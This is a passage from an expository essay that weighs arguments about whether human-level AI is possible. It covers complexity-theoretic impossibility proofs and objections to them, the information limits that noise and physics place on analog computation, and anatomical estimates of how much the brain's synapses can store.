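Even if a compact program for human-like behaviour exists, engineers have to find it. Today they mostly do this by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program to fit a large number of examples. A much-discussed theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is meant to show that this cannot work. The paper's abstract describes creating human-like or human-level cognition as "intrinsically computationally intractable" and any AI systems made in the short run as "at best decoys".

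A problem is intractable if no algorithm can solve every case of it in polynomial time. The problem here is called AI-by-Learning, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes its definition before criticising the proof. The learner receives pairs consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b, sampled from a probability distribution D. It also receives a number K, and has to find an algorithm A whose description is no longer than K. With a probability that is not negligible, the algorithm it finds must satisfy

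Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a low standard. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. For situations of size n = 1,000 and a required margin over guessing of 1/n, the algorithm would pass by succeeding 20.1 per cent of the time. If AI could not meet even this standard, it surely could not reach human level.

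The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The link between the two problems works like this:

1. Suppose that a fast learner could solve AI-by-Learning for every distribution.
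2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is correct, so a random guess succeeds half the time.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the learner will sometimes find a program that clearly beats guessing. If no short program beats guessing, the learner cannot find one.
4. Run the learner several times and test its programs on new examples. If one of them clearly does better than a coin, the first case is true. Otherwise the second almost certainly is.

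A fast learner would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists assume that some of those problems have no fast solution, even with algorithms that make random choices, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast learner can solve AI-by-Learning for every distribution.

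The theorem limits computation and sampling, and has little to do with storage. In the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short program that predicts everything perfectly exists but is hard to find. A 1,000-bit program takes up only 125 bytes, but there are about 10^301 strings of that length, too many to try one by one. Adding memory would not shorten the search. A fast learner also has time to look at only a limited number of examples. The Dutch trade publication Computable accordingly summarized the claim as saying that there will never be enough computing power for machine learning to produce human-level AI.

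### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the meaning of the distribution D changes during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal explanation, but it can be almost any distribution in the proof, because the labelled strings in step 2 need not resemble anything people do. A learner might work very well on human behaviour but fail on those strings, and then step 2 would not produce a solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.

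He illustrates this by replacing "human-level AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even show that no computer can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

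An example from language shows the same thing without a neural network. Suppose a program must learn to predict the next word someone writes from 50,000 possibilities, and 100 of them would be acceptable at a typical point in a text. Guessing would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time. A program that always answers "the" would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, because roughly one English word in twenty is "the". That program easily meets the theorem's standard, although it is useless as an imitation of a person. The standard is so low that it is hard to meet only on data much less regular than what people write.

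Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict D by requiring that some efficient program can generate the examples. Guerzhoy answers that this requirement is much too weak to single out human behaviour. An efficient program can generate strings that no person would write. It can also generate examples in which each "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that no known method can learn the pattern.

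Another defence is that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions, and reason that the task can only be harder for real engineers. Guerzhoy replies that they made Dr Ingenia's task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring a method that works for arbitrary distributions when real engineers only need one that works for human behaviour.

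A more promising way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour contains patterns that nobody can learn. People can follow complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, and could in principle compute a hash function that way. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. Learning may become much easier if the data include the person's written working, and without it the task may become artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. No human observer could predict those messages either, so failing to do so would not make a machine less human-like. People may also follow only algorithms that are close to known ones, which a learner could find as computer code in its training data.

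### What a worst-case result implies for a particular learner

The dispute is about whether a result for arbitrary distributions applies to the distribution of human behaviour. Given the complexity assumption, the proof establishes that every fast learner fails on some distribution. The conclusion about AI requires that every fast learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour in particular. That does not follow, because the distribution a given learner fails on may have nothing to do with people.

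Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can make a logical formula true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for formulas built from clauses of at most two variables each. Someone who claims that a particular formula is hard therefore has to point to features of that formula, and the same goes for someone who claims that human behaviour is too hard to learn.

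A practical learner also has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, the type of neural network that succeeded on ImageNet, look for local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. This helps with photographs but would be useless if the pixels were shuffled at random. The theorem guarantees that such a network fails on some problem, but that failure need not matter to an engineer who only wants to classify photographs. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij includes a relevant qualification, describing the problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

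Children show that at least one kind of learner can acquire human behaviour from a limited number of examples, helped by biases that evolution supplied, but this doesn't show that engineers can find biases that work as well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he accepts that we may never discover a good inductive bias for learning it. A proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has. Without that description, the best evidence about a particular learner is how well it predicts human behaviour that was not in its training data, and how much data and computation it needs to improve.

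## What physics says about the information a brain can hold

A single real number can contain infinite information, because its digits can go on forever without following a pattern. If the strength of a connection between two nerve cells were such a number, and the brain could use all its digits, that one connection would hold more information than all the world's computers combined. This is the best reason to think that brains differ in kind from digital machines, but its strength depends on how precisely a physical quantity can store a value.

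### A network with one infinitely precise weight

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, worked out what a neural network could do if its connection weights were exact real numbers. Their network has a fixed number of neurons, and neuron i updates its output x at each step by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here the u's are inputs from outside, the a's, b's and c's are the weights, and σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can if every weight is a ratio of whole numbers, and more than that if even one weight is an irrational number with the right digits.

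For example, suppose we number all computer programs and define a weight whose nth digit is 2 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. No program can calculate all the digits of this weight, because no program can determine in every case whether another will stop. But a network that already had the weight could determine whether program n stops by reading the nth digit.

Siegelmann and Sontag's construction works for any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols. There are only finitely many strings of each length, so some logic circuit gives all the right answers for that length. Siegelmann and Sontag write these circuits one after another as the base-9 digits of a single weight, and prove that a network of about 1,000 neurons can find and run the right circuit. With enough time, such a network can answer even questions that no Turing machine can.

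This network is like Block's lookup table, but with an infinite table stored in one number. The network does not work out the answers, so the weight must contain them from the start. Siegelmann and Sontag compare their weights to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which affect a system's behavior even if nobody can measure them exactly. But endless digits are useless to a brain unless they happen to encode answers to questions that matter to it. Evolution and learning could have set only a finite number of those digits, since both work from finite data.

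The network also needs a very precise weight. To bring each new digit to the front, it multiplies by 9 and removes the whole-number part, which also makes any error in the weight nine times larger. To read the twentieth digit, the weight must be accurate to about one part in 10^19. This is equivalent to setting the length of a one-metre rod to within a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

Over a limited time, though, a computer could do the same with finitely many digits. Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, notes that a computation of q steps needs no more than q bits of precision. At a thousand steps a second, the network would take about 2.5 × 10^12 steps in eighty years, so a computer could give every answer the network gives in a human lifetime by storing about 315 gigabytes per number.

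Siegelmann conjectured that a chaotic system as powerful as these networks describes natural phenomena, but the model assumes an environment without noise. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) applied the idea to neural computing, which treats the brain as an information system. Younger and co-workers (2017) described tests meant to verify that a physical machine, OpticARNN, can compute more than a Turing machine. No finite test can establish this, because an ordinary program could pass by storing all the answers.

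### How noise limits a continuous signal

Signals in the brain, like all physical signals, are noisy. Molecules jostle at body temperature, channels in cell membranes open and close at random, and a nerve cell does not always respond to the same input in the same way. If a signal's value is 0.5137 but noise shifts it by about 0.01 either way, the last two digits carry almost no information for the receiver.

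Claude Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, gives the exact limit:

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

The capacity is the number of bits the channel can reliably carry per use, and the ratio is the average power of the signal divided by that of the noise. A ratio of 100 gives 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about 10 levels, and a ratio of 10,000 gives 6.6 bits, enough for about 100 levels. Each additional 3.3 bits requires a ratio 100 times higher, so carrying 1,000 bits in one use would require a ratio of about 10^602. Only a channel with no noise could carry unlimited information in a single use.

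Even if a connection has an exact strength and only the readings of it are noisy, the brain could recover few extra digits by averaging many readings, because each additional bit takes four times as many. If the ratio is 100 and a cell reads the same connection a thousand times a second for eighty years, all those readings together would yield only about 24 bits, even if the strength never changed. Real connections change as people learn, and anatomists can estimate how precise they are.

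An analogue brain need not be infinitely precise. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, argues that the brain is probably an analogue computer, meaning that it represents one quantity by the size of another. An analogue machine might represent the number 86 with 86 volts, while a digital machine represents it with the binary digits 01010110 and gives each digit its own voltage.

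Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt by sound. The moth's hearing organ produces electrical pulses, called spikes, at a higher rate as the bat's call gets louder. When the spike rate is low, the moth steers away, and when it is high, the moth flies erratically or folds its wings. The spike rate represents how close the bat is, but it doesn't need infinite precision to do so. Maley points out that analogue computers can also work in separate steps, so "analogue" does not mean "continuous".

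### What noisy networks can compute

Noise also removes the extra computing power that comes from exact weights. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that any noise, however small, reduces an analogue network to a finite-state machine, even if the network has unlimited computing time and exact real-number weights.

Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

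1. A fixed number of continuous variables describes the network's state, and each variable stays within a limited range.
2. The network works in separate time steps.
3. At every step, noise spreads the state smoothly over a range of values. (The technical condition allows a few jumps.)
4. The network gives a yes-or-no answer and is right with a probability that stays above one half by some fixed margin, such as 51 per cent.

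The proof resembles the pigeonhole argument about brackets. Because of noise, an input string determines only a probability distribution over the network's possible states. If two strings require different answers, their distributions must differ enough to produce those answers reliably. Noise smooths the distributions, and in a limited space of states, only finitely many smoothed distributions can differ by that much. Given enough strings, two must have distributions too similar for the network to distinguish the strings reliably.

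The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons. Since a neuron needs time to recover after each spike, Maass and Orponen suggest a maximum of about 15 spikes in 30 milliseconds. A count from 0 to 15 has 16 possible values, so it carries at most 4 bits. The exact timing of the spikes could carry more, but it is noisy too.

Maass and Orponen also proved a partial converse. For every finite-state machine that reads strings made from two symbols, some analogue network can do the same recognition task without error, provided that noise never moves any variable by more than a certain small amount. Analogue networks with this kind of noise are therefore as powerful as computers with fixed memory.

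Gaussian noise is worse because it has no maximum size. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied networks in which noise has at least a small chance of moving the state a long way. They proved that such a network cannot reliably tell whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0 if the string can be any length. It can recognise only sets in which, for all but finitely many strings, a fixed number of symbols at the end determines whether the string belongs. The set of strings that end with a 0 is one example.

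The reason is that at every step there is a chance, c, that noise puts the network into a state that does not depend on its past. Each step therefore multiplies the influence of the first symbol by at most 1 − c. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the network needs at least 80 per cent of that influence to remain. If c is one in a thousand, the network can't maintain that accuracy beyond about 220 further symbols.

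How severely this limits memory depends on c. If c is one in a trillion, the same calculation gives 2.2 × 10^11 symbols, or seven years at a thousand symbols a second. Computer memory has random noise too, but chips keep c extremely small by repeatedly restoring each voltage to the nearer of two levels, so that small errors do not build up. A brain could also correct its errors, and the theorem does not imply that people must forget their childhoods.

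*On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends these results to a wider class of noisy machines and concludes that "any reasonable" machine of this type recognises only what a finite-state machine can. The theorems do not apply to a person with unlimited paper, but they remove the exception for exact real weights. A noisy brain without paper has the same limit on nested brackets as a computer with fixed memory.

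### The Bekenstein bound

The argument from noise is about signals and networks, so one might still suspect that the brain stores unlimited information in some finer physical detail. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, applies to all physical detail at once. It says that a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Bekenstein arrived at it by considering what would happen if someone dropped an object into a black hole. If the object held too much information, the total entropy of the universe could fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

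For an object at rest, almost all the energy comes from its mass through E = mc². The bound is then about 2.58 × 10^43 × R × m bits, with R in metres and m in kilograms. We can treat the brain as a sphere with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres:

2.58 × 10^43 × 0.067 × 1.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

This number is huge but finite. The encyclopedia article *Real computation* notes that the bound rules out real numbers of unlimited precision in the physical universe. Quantum theory describes physical systems with continuous quantities, but the bound limits how many states of a system any measurement could tell apart.

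The bound proves only that the brain's capacity is finite, not how much of that capacity the brain uses. Any other object of the same size and mass has the same bound. The figure is more than 10^27 times the top of Turing's range, but it is not an estimate of memory. It includes the exact state of every particle, and nearly all of that detail makes no difference to what a person remembers. Computers are subject to the same bound, though more practical limits will constrain them first.

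Physics therefore settles the claim about kind but leaves the claim about quantity open. A brain that used 10^30 bits would be well within the bound but would exceed the memory of any existing computer. Only evidence from anatomy and behaviour can show whether the real figure is close to that.

### Predicting one brain and behaving like a brain

A finite brain could still be too sensitive for a digital computer to copy. Turing answered this objection with the example of the differential analyser, a continuous machine that a digital computer could imitate by choosing its answers at random. The analyser is slightly unpredictable, so an interrogator can compare only how often each machine gives each answer. If the analyser prints 3.14 in 55 per cent of its runs and the computer does so in 55.1 per cent, the interrogator would need more than a million answers to notice the difference.

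Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a more ambitious argument from the brain's complexity. In simplified form, it goes:

1. The only way to build AI with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
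4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

They argue that nobody can use the laws of physics to calculate what a system like the brain will do, though they do not think the brain breaks any of those laws. In a complex system, averages over space and time lose information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples. They say machines will never reach even the general cognitive level of a crow.

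Premise 3 is plausible if "predict" means predicting exactly what one particular brain will do. Suppose a tiny difference between two brain states doubles every ten milliseconds. After one second, it has grown by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. Each extra bit of precision in the initial measurement would extend the forecast by only ten milliseconds, and noise would soon spoil even a forecast based on perfect measurements.

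But a second copy of the same brain would also fail by that standard. If we could duplicate a person down to the last atom, noise would make the two copies diverge, and each would be a poor predictor of the other, though both would still be intelligent. Human-level AI needs only to produce behaviour typical of a brain, not to predict one brain's future. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms without being able to predict whether it will rain here a month from now.

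Rapaport makes a related objection to premise 1. He argues that matching human behaviour is enough for most AI researchers, and he thinks Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to do more than people can. Human drivers have accidents, and a person under pressure may respond badly to a cry for help. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement, even if nobody could prove it perfectly safe.

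People can also build things that they cannot model exactly. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among the systems that cannot be analyzed exactly with mathematics, yet engineers build both. He adds that all models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and that thinking would be impossible if they did not.

Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would violate known laws of physics, but they identify no law that human-level AI would violate. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that the necessary mathematics will never exist. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and quotes complex-systems specialists that Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite as saying that such systems are "algorithmic".

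A better version of their argument would be that even typical human behaviour is too varied to model. Landgrebe and Smith do make this claim about language, in a passage Rapaport quotes. They call it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network that replies appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already did this, although he denied that it understood what it said. This version of the argument can at least be tested, and the evidence is against it.

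They also apply their conclusion to the intelligence explosion. They argue that an AI that designed better machines would at first need help from people, and that only a human-level AI could persuade people to help. But many companies are already trying to build better AI systems and would need little persuading.

### Inefficiency and impossibility

Another argument is that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, but too inefficiently to be practical. The philosopher Chirimuuta argued in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that brains are efficient because they exploit particular properties of living cells. A digital computer is designed so that most properties of its material don't affect its computation. It treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and it uses energy on fans and other equipment to keep everything else from interfering.

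She illustrates the difference with a person signalling by moving one arm. The arm carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and more if every angle counts, limited by how well the observer can tell angles apart. By Shannon's formula, an observer who could distinguish 100 angles would receive 6.6 bits, while seven arms that can each be up or down would carry 7 bits. The analogue method saves six arms, which matters if arms are scarce, but it does not send anything that the digital method cannot.

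Her argument about the brain has three steps:

1. Nerve tissue is costly to build and run, so evolution favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of their materials.
2. A process that makes full use of one material's properties is hard to transfer to a very different material. Much of the brain's signalling is chemical, for example, and depends on the shapes of particular molecules.
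3. A digital computer would therefore have to simulate those details, which would take far too much energy at the scale of a whole brain.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means achieving the full range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She does not rule out that artificial neural networks have, or will have, an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. Her conclusion is therefore about something close to emulation, and it leaves open whether a digital system could match human behaviour.

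The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that a simulation has to include the chemical details. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can leave out, and cites work in which a greatly simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well. The brain may use a molecule's shape to do something that a computer could do with a few lines of arithmetic. The efficiency of the brain's method therefore does not show that every other method would need an impractical amount of computing resources.

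The present difference in energy use is large. Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. But if such a cluster could do the work of one person, its electricity would cost about $200 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would be too expensive for most jobs but affordable for a few.

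A claim that the task is impossible needs much larger numbers. Simulating a brain in enough detail would be impossible for all practical purposes if it took a computer the size of a planet, but if it took the output of a few power stations, it would depend on money and on how quickly hardware improves. Chirimuuta says that more work is needed to find out which is closer to the truth, and suggests starting by estimating the computing power needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a single neural circuit.

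## Anatomical estimates of the brain's storage

The Bekenstein bound allows a brain about 10^42 bits, but nearly all of them would describe details that have nothing to do with memory. Anatomists can narrow this down by studying the parts of the brain that change during learning. Most neuroscientists think that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses, so the usual estimate of structural capacity is

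capacity = number of synapses × bits per synapse.

The number of bits a synapse can store depends on how many levels of strength can be told apart despite noise. To count these levels, we need to know the range of strengths and the size of the noise. The noise is harder to measure because it is the difference between a synapse's actual strength and the strength its history should have given it.

### Pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus

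*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to measure this noise. The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair, and contained 449 synapses. Most of these were on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, the branches where a nerve cell receives signals. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so the researchers used head volume as a measure of strength. They excluded 142 synapses that the edge of the block cut off and 20 that were not on spines, leaving 287 complete spines.

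Sometimes one axon, the fibre that carries a cell's outgoing signals, forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same signals and the same activity from the receiving cell. If a synapse's strength depends on this history, the two should end up equally strong, and any difference between them is noise. Bartol and colleagues found 17 such pairs, ten in the block and seven in tissue from two other rats.

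The pairs matched closely. Their median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, so the two volumes in a typical pair differed by about 12 per cent. For 127 pairs that shared an axon but were on different dendrites, the median was 0.39, a difference of about 55 per cent, and these pairs were no more alike than random ones. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 random pairs would match as well as the real ones only about once in 5,000 tries. Small spines matched as closely as large ones.

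The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Because the noise is a fixed percentage of a spine's size, the steps between distinguishable sizes are too, and each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one before. The number of steps that fit into the range is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits.

The factor of 1.015 comes from counting sizes as distinguishable at a discrimination threshold of 69 per cent. With this spacing, about 69 per cent of the spines that should have a given size fall within its interval, and the rest fall in a neighbouring interval. A threshold of 76 per cent would give about 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Either error rate would be unacceptable in a memory chip. If all 26 sizes were equally common and 31 per cent of readings landed on a neighbouring size, the errors would remove about 1.2 bits by Shannon's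 theory, leaving about 3.5.

The sample is also small, with seventeen pairs from one region of three young male rats. But the number of bits is not very sensitive to errors in the measured variation. If the true variation were twice as large, the same formula would give 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits.

Setting or reading a strength this precisely also takes time, because an incoming spike often fails to make a synapse release any transmitter. If each spike has a 10 per cent chance of causing a release, a synapse would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the observed precision, which would take 22 minutes at one spike a second. If the chance is 50 per cent, it would need 145 spikes, which would take two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues point out that a single spike cannot read out the stored value.

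### Why other estimates are lower

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a different method. They sorted the spine heads by volume and put the smallest in a bin with every other head that differed from it by no more than the two members of a typical pair differ from each other. The first head too large for that bin started the next one, and repeating this produced 24 bins. They used only the ten pairs from the block itself, whose median variation was 0.12.

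If all 24 sizes were equally common, a spine's size would carry 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common. The fullest bin held 36 of the 288 spine heads, or one in eight, so learning that a spine belongs to this bin provides only 3 bits. Learning that a spine is the only one in its bin would provide about 8 bits. The average over all spines, known as the Shannon entropy, was 4.1 bits.

Samavat and colleagues' method is less sensitive to unusual spines than the 2015 method. They found that adding one very large spine from an earlier study would increase the 2015 method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but would increase their own count only from 24 to 25. The 2015 method also assumes that spines fill the whole range of sizes, although the data have gaps.

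Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal across mammalian brains*, obtained a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine. They collected published measurements from eight kinds of mammal, including humans, but had no matched pairs from which to measure noise. Instead they assumed that noise comes from random changes in the number of molecules of actin, a protein that gives spines their shape. For a population with an average spine volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres, their formula gives a noise step of about a third of the average. The most information such a population could carry is then

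log₂(2.718 × average volume / noise step) ≈ 3 bits.

The estimates differ mainly because Karbowski and Urban use the same step size for all the spines in a population, while Bartol and colleagues use smaller steps for smaller spines. In the example, the fixed step is about 0.033 cubic micrometres, which is too large to distinguish a spine of 0.005 from one six times larger, at 0.03. Bartol and colleagues' 2015 method would put about eleven steps between them. For spine volumes in the rat hippocampus, Karbowski and Urban get 2.7 to 2.8 bits instead of 4.7.

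The matched pairs support the smaller steps, since small spines matched as closely as large ones. Karbowski and Urban also report that changing their assumed noise by half can change the number of bits by as much as 40 per cent. But their data cover many species and brain regions, while the matched pairs come from one region in three rats. It seems reasonable to use the whole range from 1.9 to 4.7 bits.

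### The total for a human brain

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in small samples and scaling up to the full volume of tissue, which gives roughly 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. As a check, Karbowski and Urban use an average density of 5 × 10^11 synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At that density, the range corresponds to 360 to 640 cubic centimetres of cortex, which is about the volume people have.

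Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives:

- 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 1.9 bits = 3.4 × 10^14 bits, or about 43 terabytes
- 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits = 1.5 × 10^15 bits, or about 188 terabytes

The table shows how much of this range comes from the choice of method.

| Estimate | How the noise was found | Bits per synapse | Total for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
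| Bartol and colleagues | Measured in 17 pairs | 4.7 | 106 to 188 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | Measured in 10 pairs | 4.1 to 4.6 | 92 to 184 terabytes |
| Karbowski and Urban | Assumed from actin | 1.9 to 3.4 | 43 to 136 terabytes |

These totals are close to the top of the range that Turing reported in 1950, and a handful of large hard drives could hold them. The spine sizes are measurements, but the totals are extrapolations that depend on several assumptions:

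1. **Only strength stores information.** Samavat and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because chemical and structural changes that do not affect the size of a spine might store more.
2. **The synapses that researchers measured are typical of the human brain.** The rat block had about 2.5 × 10^12 synapses per cubic centimetre, five times the average density for cortex, so it is clearly not typical in every way. Karbowski and Urban also found that spines in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, vary much less in size and carry less than half of the possible information.
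3. **Synapses are independent.** The matched pairs show that this is not quite true. If two synapses always have the same strength, the second adds no information.
4. **Differences in size record something.** The stones in a heap of gravel also vary in size, but they don't remember anything. Entropy measures how much information the sizes could carry, and some of the variation between spines may be accidental.
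5. **Strengths last.** Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, although large ones can persist for months or years.

The first assumption could make the estimate too low. The third, fourth and fifth could make it too high, and the second could do either.

### What a network can retrieve

The brain probably cannot recall as much information as its synapses hold. An engineer with a perfect microscope could read each synapse separately, but a nerve cell responds to the combined effect of thousands of them. Theorists study this problem with attractor networks, in which a memory is a pattern of activity that sustains itself once it starts.

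The simplest example is the Willshaw model. Each memory is a set of neurons that are active together. Every synapse starts at 0, and storing a memory permanently switches the synapses between its neurons to 1. To recall the memory, we activate its neurons and let every neuron with enough active inputs fire. The memory is intact if exactly the same set stays active.

Each new memory switches on more synapses. Eventually, when the network recalls a memory, a neuron that isn't part of it receives as much input as the neurons that are, so it fires too and introduces an error. The network therefore becomes unreliable before it has used the full capacity of its synapses. Each synapse could hold one bit, but even an infinitely large network can retrieve at most ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per synapse.

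In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (2014), Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel calculated the capacity of more realistic networks. In one of their models, the network sees each pattern only once, and synapses can weaken as well as strengthen, so new memories gradually overwrite old ones. This network can keep learning indefinitely, but its ideal capacity is lower than that of the Willshaw model. The theoretical limits apply to infinite networks, and finite networks approach them extremely slowly as they grow. Networks of tens of thousands of neurons reached only 20 to 40 per cent of the limit. Accepting slightly imperfect recall raised the number of memories by about 30 per cent.

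If the ideal limit were one bit per synapse and the brain reached 20 to 40 per cent of that limit, people could retrieve about 4.5 to 16 terabytes. This is only an illustration, since the brain is not one large attractor network.

More levels of synaptic strength might not add much memory capacity. Dubreuil and colleagues expect synapses with several levels to give broadly similar results to those with two. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, likewise say that in biologically plausible models there is a firm limit on how much synaptic strengths can contribute to capacity, even if they are infinitely precise. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 4.7 bits in a spine's size as 4.7 bits of usable memory.

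All of these results come from models that assume very simple neurons and random, unrelated memories, whereas real memories have much in common. Experimenters have not measured how many bits per synapse a living brain can retrieve.

### How rewiring could add capacity

The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, so it could store information in which cells are connected. Knoblauch and colleagues modelled this with "potential synapses", places where an axon and a dendrite are close enough for a spine to join them. A synapse that could connect to any of n cells can store up to log₂ n bits in its location alone. With 10,000 possible partners, that would be about 13 bits, nearly three times as much as its strength stores.

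That is an upper limit for one synapse, and we cannot simply multiply it by the number of synapses, because a neuron has thousands of them and swapping two of equal strength leaves its list of partners unchanged. If one potential synapse in four exists, recording which ones do takes about 3.2 bits per actual synapse, which would add about 73 to 130 terabytes to the total for a human brain. Rewiring could roughly double the estimate.

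Knoblauch and colleagues give the example of a small, fully connected network with 49 synapses. After learning, 21 of them were still at 0 and did nothing, so the network could remove them and recall the same memories with the other 28. This raised the information stored per synapse by 75 per cent but left the total information unchanged. The total increases only if the network uses the freed resources to grow synapses in more useful places.

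As the networks in their simulations kept growing and removing synapses, the synapses gradually moved to where they were needed to store the memories. Four short learning sessions worked better than a single session of the same total length, as they do for people. This similarity makes the model more credible, but it does not show how much information real brains store by rewiring. The model also needs many repetitions of the same memories, so rewiring would be a slow way to store a single event.

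### Astrocytes

About half of the brain's cells are not neurons. Some of these are astrocytes, star-shaped cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses. When a synapse is active, the astrocyte's calcium level rises, and it can then release chemicals that affect the synapse.

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, built a mathematical model in which astrocytes greatly increase memory capacity. The number of memories that a network of N neurons can store grows in proportion to N³ in their model, compared with N in a standard network. For N = 1,000, that is something like a billion memories instead of a thousand.

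The extra capacity comes from couplings between the processes. The model has one process for each of the N² synapses, and each process influences every other process in the same astrocyte with a separately adjustable strength, which gives about N⁴ couplings. With 1,000 neurons, there are a million processes and a trillion couplings. A billion memories of 1,000 bits each come to a trillion bits, or about one bit per coupling. Each coupling therefore stores no more than an ordinary synapse would, but there are a million times as many couplings as synapses.

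Kozachkov and colleagues calculate that storing K memories requires each process to have about K/N connections to other processes. If each process is connected to only a few neighbours, the number of memories grows only in proportion to N, as it does without astrocytes.

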